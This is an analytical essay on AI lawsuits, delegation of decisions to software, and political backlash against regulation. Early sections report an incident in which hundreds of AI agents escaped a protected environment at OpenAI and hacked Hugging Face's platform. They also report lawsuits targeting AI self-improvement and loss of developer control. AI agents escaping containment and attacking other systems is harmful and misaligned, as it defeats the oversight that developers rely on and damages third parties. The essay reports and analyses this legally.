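On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco over a society-wide risk. They asked for two orders, described in EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of filing. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

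The second request is to limit delegation by requiring people to be in charge of a particular kind of work, no matter how well the software could do it. Few of the cases discussed so far involved a request as direct as this.

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

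- having AI improve itself, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that their developers could lose control of

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for harm to the public at large. A public nuisance claim suits a combined harm better than a claim about one person's refusal letter does.

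The nonprofits' evidence is unusually strong for a case about future risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. The nonprofits then quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also say Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

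The nonprofits' standing is less secure. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in federal court. But California's highest court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could sue under this same law because it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. The nonprofits therefore had good reason to choose a state court.

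By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, so the defences can only be predicted. The companies will probably dispute standing and argue that the feared catastrophe is speculative. They can also ask the judge to decline the case, as California courts may do when an unfair competition claim would require them to set complex economic policy. And they may point to voluntary safeguards. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks in September, although it has no mandatory timeline or sanctions.

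The best objection is to the size of the remedy. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems substantial but thinks it much harder to prove that a court may suspend a whole category of technology. He also points out that people may be able to control a system they don't fully understand, since they use aircraft and medicines they can't completely predict. Lawyers were already sceptical in September about suing before a disaster happens, judging by the Law360 headline *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say*.

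Public officials can sue more easily. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can use the same unfair competition law without having lost any money himself. On 15 November he sued OpenAI over the July attack, as the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight, and that the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. The case has one defendant, one victim and a date, so it is more likely to succeed than the nonprofits' case, but it deals much less with where AI development is going.

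A federal judge sent Florida's case against OpenAI back to state court, so it is proceeding in the court the state chose (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state's request for outside oversight was still pending in November. But after the state made that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI was also facing intense public criticism.

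These lawsuits have all drawn attention, and a lawsuit over gradual delegation would be weaker than any of them. Its plaintiffs could not point to an event like the July attack, and no chief executive has given a numerical estimate of the danger of caseworkers clicking "confirm". If the nonprofits fail because the harm is too general, a claimants' association worried about the total amount of delegation can expect to fail too.

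### When the software makes fewer mistakes

Many of the best-known victories against automated decisions, including those over Michigan's fraud findings and Robodebt, depended on evidence that the systems had made terrible mistakes. A more accurate system would not produce this evidence, but people would still not be making the decisions.

Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 100,000 claims a year, and it gets 3,000 wrong where staff would get 8,000 wrong. A claimant asks a judge to have staff decide claims again. Under the *Mathews* test, the judge considers how much an extra safeguard would reduce mistakes, and this one would add 5,000. The 3,000 people with wrong decisions can still appeal individually, but the agency can correct those cases and keep using the software.

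*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites research suggesting that algorithms can improve on biased or inattentive judges in bail decisions and that AI can diagnose better than many doctors. Caputo adds that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone finds the problem.

Lawsuits about errors could speed up delegation to AI. An agency learns what to fix from each successful case, and the repaired system is easier to defend and to sell to other agencies. When AI systems are more accurate, deciding without them can also create legal liability. The tugboat owner in *The T.J. Hooper* was liable for failing to use radios, and a hospital might one day be liable for letting a doctor decide without a more accurate AI system.

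Some rules apply however accurate the software is, but an office can usually satisfy them without giving up much automation.

| Rule | Why accuracy is no defence | How delegation can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The official named in a statute must decide | The wrong person or body used the power | The legislature authorises automation |
| Officials must not apply a fixed policy blindly | People must be able to raise new points | The office adds an appeal to someone who will listen |
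| GDPR Article 22 | It generally forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects | The office adds a reviewer or relies on an exception |
| Agencies must announce new rules | The public had no chance to comment | The agency publishes a notice and tries again |
| Decisions must not rest on race or sex | A forbidden reason is unlawful even if it improves predictions | The supplier removes the criterion |

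The strongest rules reserve a decision for people because of who they are. An American accused of a serious crime has a right to a jury, and a prosecutor can't avoid this by showing that software judges guilt more accurately. But well over 90% of US criminal convictions now come from guilty pleas, usually after a bargain in which the defendant gives up the right to a trial. Individual agreements that courts generally treat as lawful have replaced most jury trials. A right to a human decision could fall out of use in the same way if offices offered a faster answer to anyone who waived it.

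### Ways to deal with the total

Supporters of quiet venues can reply that courts and regulators have tools for problems larger than one person's case.

A structural injunction orders an institution to reorganise and keeps it under a judge's supervision. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the US Supreme Court upheld an order for California to reduce its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity, because overcrowding was the main reason prisoners weren't getting adequate medical care. No single missed appointment would have justified that order. A judge could similarly order a benefits agency to keep enough trained staff to hear appeals properly. But the first of the two California cases began in 1990, 21 years before the ruling. The prisoners also had a constitutional right to care, and there is not yet a constitutional right to live in a society where people make most decisions.

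Class actions let many people with the same complaint sue together. When Judge McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellation of the humanities grants, she protected the whole proposed class because the government had treated everyone in it the same way. By then, judges in other cases had reinstated grants only for particular people and groups, such as researchers at the University of California (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025).

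Delegation to software should make class actions easier, because software applies one method to everyone. In 2011 the US Supreme Court threw out a class action for about 1.5 million women who worked at Walmart, largely because local managers had made the pay and promotion decisions separately. A case against a common supplier, like Mobley's against Workday, can also reach many employers at once. But members of a class must still share a legal injury, so a class action can cover thousands of unfair rejections but not the thousands of fair ones, even though those also moved decisions away from people.

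Environmental law comes closest to dealing with harm that builds up from individually lawful steps. From 1978, US regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act required agencies to consider "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". An agency approving one road through a wetland had to consider the roads already there. A similar rule for AI would require a ministry to report how many of its decisions people still make and how the next AI system would change that number.

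NEPA has weaknesses as a model. It makes an agency study the damage a project would do but doesn't stop the agency from going ahead. The White House withdrew the NEPA regulations in 2025, and the Supreme Court ruled the same year that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. Still, a rule for government AI might not need a new statute. OMB already tells federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses and could ask them to add the share of decisions that a person made.

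Regulators who supervise a whole sector could do more. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors paid more attention to risks across the system, because banks that look safe individually can fail together. Supervisors could ask every lender how many loan decisions its staff make without seeing a score, and publish the total each year. They might also require all lenders to have staff decide a random 5% of applications unaided. Every competitor would bear the cost, so the rule wouldn't put one company at a disadvantage as an order against it alone would. The requirement would still need a legal basis, and a banking regulator has no authority over hospitals or schools.

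### What administrative law suggests about delegating to AI

Administrative law has dealt with a similar problem for a long time. Legislatures give power to agencies that know more than they do and may pursue different goals. Caputo uses this experience to consider a narrower question, which is when people should let AI systems help govern AI. He draws five lessons:

1. Legislatures and courts can balance an agency's freedom to do its job against the risk that it strays from its purpose.
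2. Delegation should have a specific, limited purpose, and people should keep some decisions. Caputo's candidates include critical risk thresholds and the use of autonomous AI by the military.
3. Procedure can partly make up for a lack of expertise. A judge who can't assess a chemical limit can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons.
4. Public participation improves decisions and makes them more legitimate.
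5. Relying on someone else's greater expertise is sometimes right.

Caputo would let an AI system do the research for a threshold that triggers a full safety evaluation, provided people gave it clear guidance. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. He calls the analysis preliminary.

These lessons are useful for deciding how to make a particular delegation, but administrative law has a poor record of limiting the total power delegated. Congress is supposed to delegate only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, but the Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for breaking this rule since the 1930s. It has judged each statute separately and found nearly every one acceptable, while the power of agencies has grown enormously. That may well have been good for the country, since Congress could hardly have set every safety limit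 itself. But it gives little reason to hope that judges will notice when many reasonable delegations to AI add up to too much.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that the trouble starts with how the law classifies AI, because lawmakers keep treating it as a familiar kind of thing, such as a product, a platform or infrastructure. Data protection rules, for instance, give individuals rights to an explanation and a remedy. They do little about an AI system's effect on public debate or on who holds power, because that effect doesn't violate any one person's rights.

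One proposal is to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises. The term refers to their function, since some systems now make important decisions and shape people's choices. It doesn't imply that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood. The proposal maps how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors, and calls for checks and balances like those in a constitution.

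This diagnosis fits the obstacles in this section well because it explains why a series of individual claims can miss a change in who holds power. But the proposed classification has two drawbacks. First, Michigan's officials tried to blame MiDAS for taking people's money, and calling an AI system an actor could make that excuse sound more credible, even if nobody intends it to. Second, the classification wouldn't cover delegation to simple programs. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a society could hand over half its decisions to thousands of such programs, none of which would count as a societal actor.

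### What only legislatures and treaties can reach

Some decisions should perhaps stay with people even where software is more accurate. Choosing which ones means accepting more mistakes in return for more human control, and an elected legislature has a much better claim to make that choice than a judge or a standards committee. A legislature can also fund the caseworkers needed to carry it out, whom no court would order an office to hire.

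The economic part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is even further beyond what case-by-case venues can decide. If states stop depending on their citizens' work for revenue, no one can restore that dependence by suing. Changes to taxes, welfare and the ownership of AI companies would have to come from legislatures.

Addressing competition between countries requires international agreement. Even if the nonprofits in San Francisco won everything they asked for, developers in China could continue, and so could any American company that isn't a defendant. An agreement about the most powerful models is conceivable because few companies can build them. It would be much harder to agree on how many loan or benefits decisions people should make, since each government would have to trust the others' counts of how many cases their caseworkers actually read.

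## Do quiet gains survive once they become visible?

Legislatures can limit delegation in ways that courts and regulators can't, but they can also undo what courts and regulators have done. An obscure ruling or technical rule may last only because nobody with the power to reverse it is paying attention. If so, supporters of quiet venues could lose their gains as soon as those gains start to matter.

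### The backlash thesis

The best-known version of this worry comes from the legal historian Klarman (1994). *How Brown Changed Race Relations* traces what happened after the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. The ruling united white southerners' previously scattered resistance to racial change, and politics in almost every southern state moved to the right on race. Committed segregationists won office, and in the early 1960s some of them used police dogs and fire hoses on peaceful protesters in front of television cameras. The pictures led millions of previously indifferent northern whites to support the civil rights laws that Congress passed in 1964 and 1965.

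In this account, the backlash eventually helped the cause. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black citizens registered to vote rose from 6.7% in 1964 to 59.4% in 1968. But Klarman later emphasized the damage more, writing that rulings ahead of public opinion "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause they purport to advance".

Klarman also reports a survey from the summer of 1955 in which 60% of southern whites had discussed the ruling in the past week, compared with 17% of northern whites. The ruling drew attention mainly in the region where most white people opposed it. It worked better where resistance was weaker, as in Kentucky, where 28.4% of Black children attended school with white children by 1957–58, up from none in 1954.

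### Same-sex marriage in the courts

Klarman and Rosenberg both extended their arguments to same-sex marriage. Campaigners won major cases in Hawaii in 1993, Vermont in 1999 and Massachusetts in 2003, and each victory led to new bans elsewhere. In *Beyond Backlash*, Keck (2009) compared state laws in May 1993 and November 2008 to check whether gay rights as a whole had gone backwards.

| Number of US states that | 1993 | 2008 |
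|---|---|---|
| banned same-sex marriage by statute | 3 | 45 |
| banned it in their constitution | 0 | 27 |
| made consensual sodomy a crime | 23 | 0 |
| outlawed job discrimination based on sexual orientation | 8 | 20 |
| gave same-sex couples some legal rights | 0 | 11 |
| issued marriage licences to same-sex couples | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows make the campaigners' losses look worse than they were, because no state had recognised same-sex marriage in 1993 and the statutory bans took away nothing that couples already had. The constitutional bans did more harm. In 17 states their wording covered, or might cover, civil unions and similar arrangements, and Michigan's highest court ruled that public employers there could no longer offer benefits to employees' domestic partners.

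Election results were also mixed. Sixteen Vermont legislators who had supported civil unions lost their seats in 2000, but the governor who signed the law easily won re-election. In Massachusetts, supporters of same-sex marriage gained seats after the ruling, and by 2007 its opponents couldn't get the votes of the quarter of legislators needed to advance a proposed ban. California's voters overturned their court's decision within six months.

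Keck makes a good case that the lawsuits did not leave the movement worse off overall. Showing that they caused the progress is harder, because public opinion was already changing and Keck credits litigation with some laws that legislatures might have passed anyway.

### Testing for backlash directly

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, define backlash as a large, negative and lasting shift in opinion in response to an event that threatens the status quo. They recruited 2,402 people online and randomly assigned each to read one of four invented news stories, about a court legalising same-sex marriage, a legislature legalising it, a gay pride parade, or gun control. They then asked everyone about same-sex marriage, how much the issue mattered to them, and how warmly they felt towards gay people.

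People who read about the court's decision were no more hostile than the others. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016) report the same of evangelical Christians in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, a summary for a general audience. They also surveyed a new sample just after the Supreme Court's two major gay rights rulings of June 2013 and found no backlash against those either.

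With four equal groups of about 600, a yes-or-no question would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about eight percentage points, which is enough to find a large backlash in the whole sample. But if a fifth of the respondents were evangelicals, a comparison among them could reliably detect only shifts of about 18 points or more. Questions with a finer scale could detect somewhat smaller shifts. Answers given straight after reading a story also can't show whether a shift lasts, although the researchers found no sign of backlash in larger surveys over time.

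If public opinion didn't turn, the bans need another explanation. *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, points to political elites, who organise opposition that looks like a popular revolt. This matters for automated decisions because a trade association can campaign against a rule most voters have never heard of.

### The seat belt interlock

From August 1973, US regulators required an ignition interlock in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as airbags. The interlock stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Ford had proposed an interlock in 1970 while resisting an airbag requirement, according to *Safety Sells*, a history by the insurer-funded research group IIHS. A congressman later said the rule resulted from White House intervention after Henry Ford met President Nixon.

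Everyone who bought a 1974 model noticed the seat belt interlock. Drivers complained that it was inconvenient, broke down and interfered with their freedom. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. But the interlock did increase belt use. In one survey, 44% of drivers with an interlock wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8% of those whose cars had only a buzzer and light.

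The House voted 339 to 49 to end the requirement in August 1974, and President Ford signed the ban that October, about 14 months after the rule took effect. Carmakers had also lobbied for the ban, and Mother Jones (1977) reported that some congressional staff believed Ford Motor Company had written the original amendment. But the vote would probably not have been so lopsided without the angry drivers.

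Congress banned the regulator, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), from requiring interlocks or warning buzzers that sound for more than eight seconds, and gave itself a veto over any future rule that seat belts alone couldn't satisfy. But the same law strengthened the agency's power to recall defective cars. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), describe how NHTSA then largely gave up writing ambitious rules and concentrated on recalls. They attribute much of this shift to the courts, where the agency had lost six of its first ten cases about its rules, so Congress's reaction was only part of the cause.

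### Advertising to children

In April 1978 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand what advertising is for. The proposal would also have banned advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to rot their teeth. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) describes what followed.

Food companies, broadcasters and advertisers objected, and so did *The Washington Post*, which usually supported the FTC. Its editorial said the plan would turn the agency into "a great national nanny" and that protecting children from their parents' weaknesses was not the government's job. In 1980, about two years after the formal proposal, Congress let the FTC's funding run out, and the agency briefly had to close. Congress then barred the FTC from using unfairness as the legal ground for adopting the proposal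 or anything substantially similar.

Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau in 2004, thinks Congress reacted to a proposal that went much too far and that lobbying can't fully explain the response. But *The FTC in the 1980's* (Riegel, 1981) describes how several industries that the agency had investigated used its funding law to settle their own grievances. Congress also cut back the FTC's authority over funeral homes, insurance and product standards, none of which involved cereal advertisements. The proposal had given companies with separate complaints a chance to act together.

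Of the three agencies, the FTC suffered the broadest damage. Congress did not renew its authorisation for more than a decade. The FTC could still bring individual cases, and it later followed specific instructions from Congress to write rules protecting children from expensive telephone lines and from websites that collected their data.

### The ergonomics rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on 14 November 2000 to reduce injuries from repetitive or awkward work. Employers had until October 2001 to comply, so few of them or their workers could have had direct experience of it. Business groups noticed immediately and objected that one employee's injury could force a company to set up a full programme (Congressional Record). The US Chamber of Commerce predicted billions of dollars in costs without any proven benefit, although a scientific panel had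 just found evidence that such programmes could help.

President Clinton protected OSHA's ergonomics rule by threatening to veto a spending bill that would have blocked it. The rule took effect four days before George W. Bush replaced him. ISHN's *It's all over for OSHA's ergo rule* reports that Congress then used the Congressional Review Act for the first time. This 1996 law lets Congress cancel new regulations quickly. The Senate voted for repeal 56 to 44, and the House did so 223 to 206 after an hour of debate. Bush signed the repeal on 20 March 2001, 126 days after OSHA issued the rule.

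The repeal also stops OSHA from issuing a "substantially similar" rule unless Congress passes a new law, as Haynes Boone's *OSHA Ergonomics Rule Repealed* (2001) explains. So OSHA ended up with less power than if it had never finished the rule, though its other powers were unaffected.

### A rule that survived

NHTSA's 1984 airbag rule is a useful comparison with the interlock because the same agency was trying to solve the same problem. The airbag rule was better known than most technical rules, but it survived much worse publicity than the interlock had received.

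According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the rule phased in airbags or automatic belts, but opponents could get the requirement cancelled if states covering two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat belt laws by 1989. Too few did, so the requirement stayed, but the new state laws helped raise belt use from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% by 2002. In 1991 Congress passed a law requiring airbags.

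During the 1990s, airbags killed dozens of children in otherwise survivable crashes, and the press covered the deaths heavily. The federal airbag requirement survived, though the deaths and publicity could easily have ended it. NHTSA allowed less forceful airbags and let some owners install an off switch, and Congress told the agency to require safer designs. By 2001, airbags had saved about 8,400 lives.

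Drivers don't have to do anything about an airbag on an ordinary day, whereas the interlock annoyed people several times a week. The airbag rule had also started slowly and was backed by a statute by the time the bad news came, and the agency could fix the product without abandoning the requirement.

### What has happened to rules on automated decisions

The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Previously, an organisation needed one of the article's three exceptions, such as explicit consent, to leave a significant decision entirely to software. Rijo explains that such decisions are now generally allowed with safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data. According to Huq, the safeguards let people get information about the decision, respond to it, have a human intervene and contest the result. A refused borrower may still get a human review,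 but the lender no longer needs an exception to automate the refusal.

Ministers in both Conservative and Labour governments wanted to make automation easier. The Conservatives suggested dropping Article 22 in 2021, before the *SCHUFA* judgment extended it to credit scores, so the effort to change it was not a reaction to that ruling. Their bill failed to pass before the 2024 election, and the Labour government then passed a similar change.

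In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and clarifying that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal came two years after the court in *SCHUFA* read the article as a prohibition, so it looks more like a response to a court victory than the British change does. It needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments. Rijo still described the original article as the law in October 2026, writing that the Commission had "tried" to change the reading.

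Australia's Parliament went further and changed the law retroactively. For many years until December 2020, officials used a method called income apportionment when a worker's pay period did not match the fortnight for which she claimed benefits. Suppose her payslip showed A$1,400 for 14 days, and only the last seven fell within the benefit fortnight. Officials would count A$700, even if she had worked all her shifts in the first week and earned nothing in the second. Unlike Robodebt, this method used real payslips, but it too assumed that income was earned evenly over time.

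After adverse rulings on apportionment, a 2025 law declared the method valid for the earlier years and set up a scheme offering payments of up to A$600. Apportionment had affected a very large number of benefit payments, and recalculating them all from old records would have been expensive and sometimes impossible. But the 2025 law also shows that legislation can retrospectively take away what claimants would have gained from being right about the law.

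The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 on the algorithmic scores that employers buy about workers. It withdrew the guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, after the Trump administration took over. The president had also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, where a neutral-looking criterion disadvantages a protected group. A lender's software can have this effect without using race or sex directly. Lenders must still give specific reasons for refusing credit, however complicated their software is, because a statute requires it.

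### Which of these were backlash?

In the strict sense, backlash requires the public to turn against a decision because of what the decision did. Most of these reversals had other causes.

| Reversal | Main cause | Backlash in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Seat belt interlock | Angry drivers | Yes, though carmakers also lobbied |
| Children's advertising | Industries using the FTC's funding law | Partly, because the plan also looked absurd to outsiders |
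| Ergonomics rule | Business groups, once a change of government gave them an opening | No |
| US guidance on algorithmic scores | A change of government | No |
| UK Article 22 | Ministers who wanted easier automation | No |
| Australian income apportionment | A government limiting the cost of past mistakes | No |

The US federal memoranda on AI were also replaced after a change of government. The EU proposal is not in the table because it had not reversed anything.

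Six cases are too few to show how often each cause operates, and several had more than one. But they suggest that public anger, which the usual advice to move slowly is meant to avoid, is the less common danger. Moving slowly would not have saved the British Article 22, and it might have hurt the ergonomics rule, which lost its protection when Clinton left office. A claimants' association would do better to read funding bills and "technical" amendments, because its opponents can use quiet venues too.

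### Is it legitimate to avoid attention?

There is also a moral objection to quiet venues. Campaigners who avoid the public because they expect to lose a vote are acting without people's consent. Requiring human review costs money and can delay other people's payments, and voters might reasonably prefer faster decisions. On this view, a later repeal just corrects a decision that lacked democratic consent.

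Supporters reply that courts and agencies apply laws passed by elected legislatures. A woman whose benefits stop without explanation doesn't need majority support to demand a reason. The legislature can still change the law, as Australia's did, but it then has to take responsibility openly. Voters never agreed to let the benefits office stop reading files either, so leaving things as they are has no more public consent behind it than intervening does.

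This reply is strongest when the law is fairly specific, as with the duty to explain a refusal of credit. It is much weaker when an agency bases a sweeping new policy on a word such as "unfair", as the FTC did with children's advertising, or when a committee decides how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. Those decisions involve choosing who should bear a burden, and a general statute passed decades ago is little evidence that the public has agreed to them.

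An open procedure doesn't fully solve this problem. The FTC received more than 60,000 pages of comments on its proposal, and OSHA held five sets of public hearings, but most people affected by a rule will never read a notice or attend a hearing. Still, a public process that few people follow is much easier for campaigners to defend than one designed to keep people out, like the European migration meetings that Guiraudon studied. The public process is especially easy to defend if campaigners would be willing to explain the rule to the people who will pay for it.

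### What makes a gain last

Keck explains that even unpopular rulings can be hard to reverse in the United States because opponents must get a bill through every stage of a slow legislature, as supporters of change would have had to do without the ruling. This protection depends on the country and on where the rule is written. An agency can withdraw guidance in a day, while repealing a statute takes a vote in the legislature. A British government with a majority can replace a statute fairly easily, whereas changing an EU law requires agreement between institutions that often disagree. California's court had relied on the state constitution, but voters there can amend it by a simple majority.

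A gain is also safer when people know they have it. More than 6,000 same-sex couples married in Massachusetts in the first eight months, and many of them then lobbied to keep their marriages. Human review creates a weaker group of defenders, because claimants may never learn that a caseworker corrected a software error in their case. Telling claimants about these corrections would cost little and might help. Unions and legal aid offices could also defend the rule, since they see many cases.

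The burden on everyone else also matters. If an office had to have a person read every claim before paying it, a simple application might take six weeks instead of two days, and human review could become as unpopular as the interlock. An office could instead review only the claims its software proposes to refuse. If the software would approve 7,000 of 10,000 claims, and each review took a caseworker 30 minutes, reviewing the 3,000 proposed refusals would take 1,500 hours, compared with 5,000 hours for reviewing every claim. The 7,000 people would get their money immediately, and only those whom review might help would have to wait. Medicare's rule for private insurers already works roughly this way. However, software would control the approvals, including any that were wrong.

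Researchers could test some of this by adapting Bishin and colleagues' experiment. One group would read that a court had required human review of benefit refusals, another would read that a legislature had, and a third would read an unrelated story. Half of those reading about the requirement would also learn that it delayed payments by a month. If support fell only among people told about the delay, the burden would matter more than the court's involvement. The researchers would need to question the same people again several months later to see whether any shift lasted.

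Researchers could study this outside an experiment by listing every ruling and rule on automated decisions from a given period and following each one for ten years. They would have to measure press coverage from before anyone proposed a repeal, since repeals attract coverage too. If well-known rules disappeared more often than obscure ones of the same legal rank, exposure would probably be dangerous. Keeping quiet would offer little protection if obscure rules disappeared just as often, through funding bills and changes of minister.
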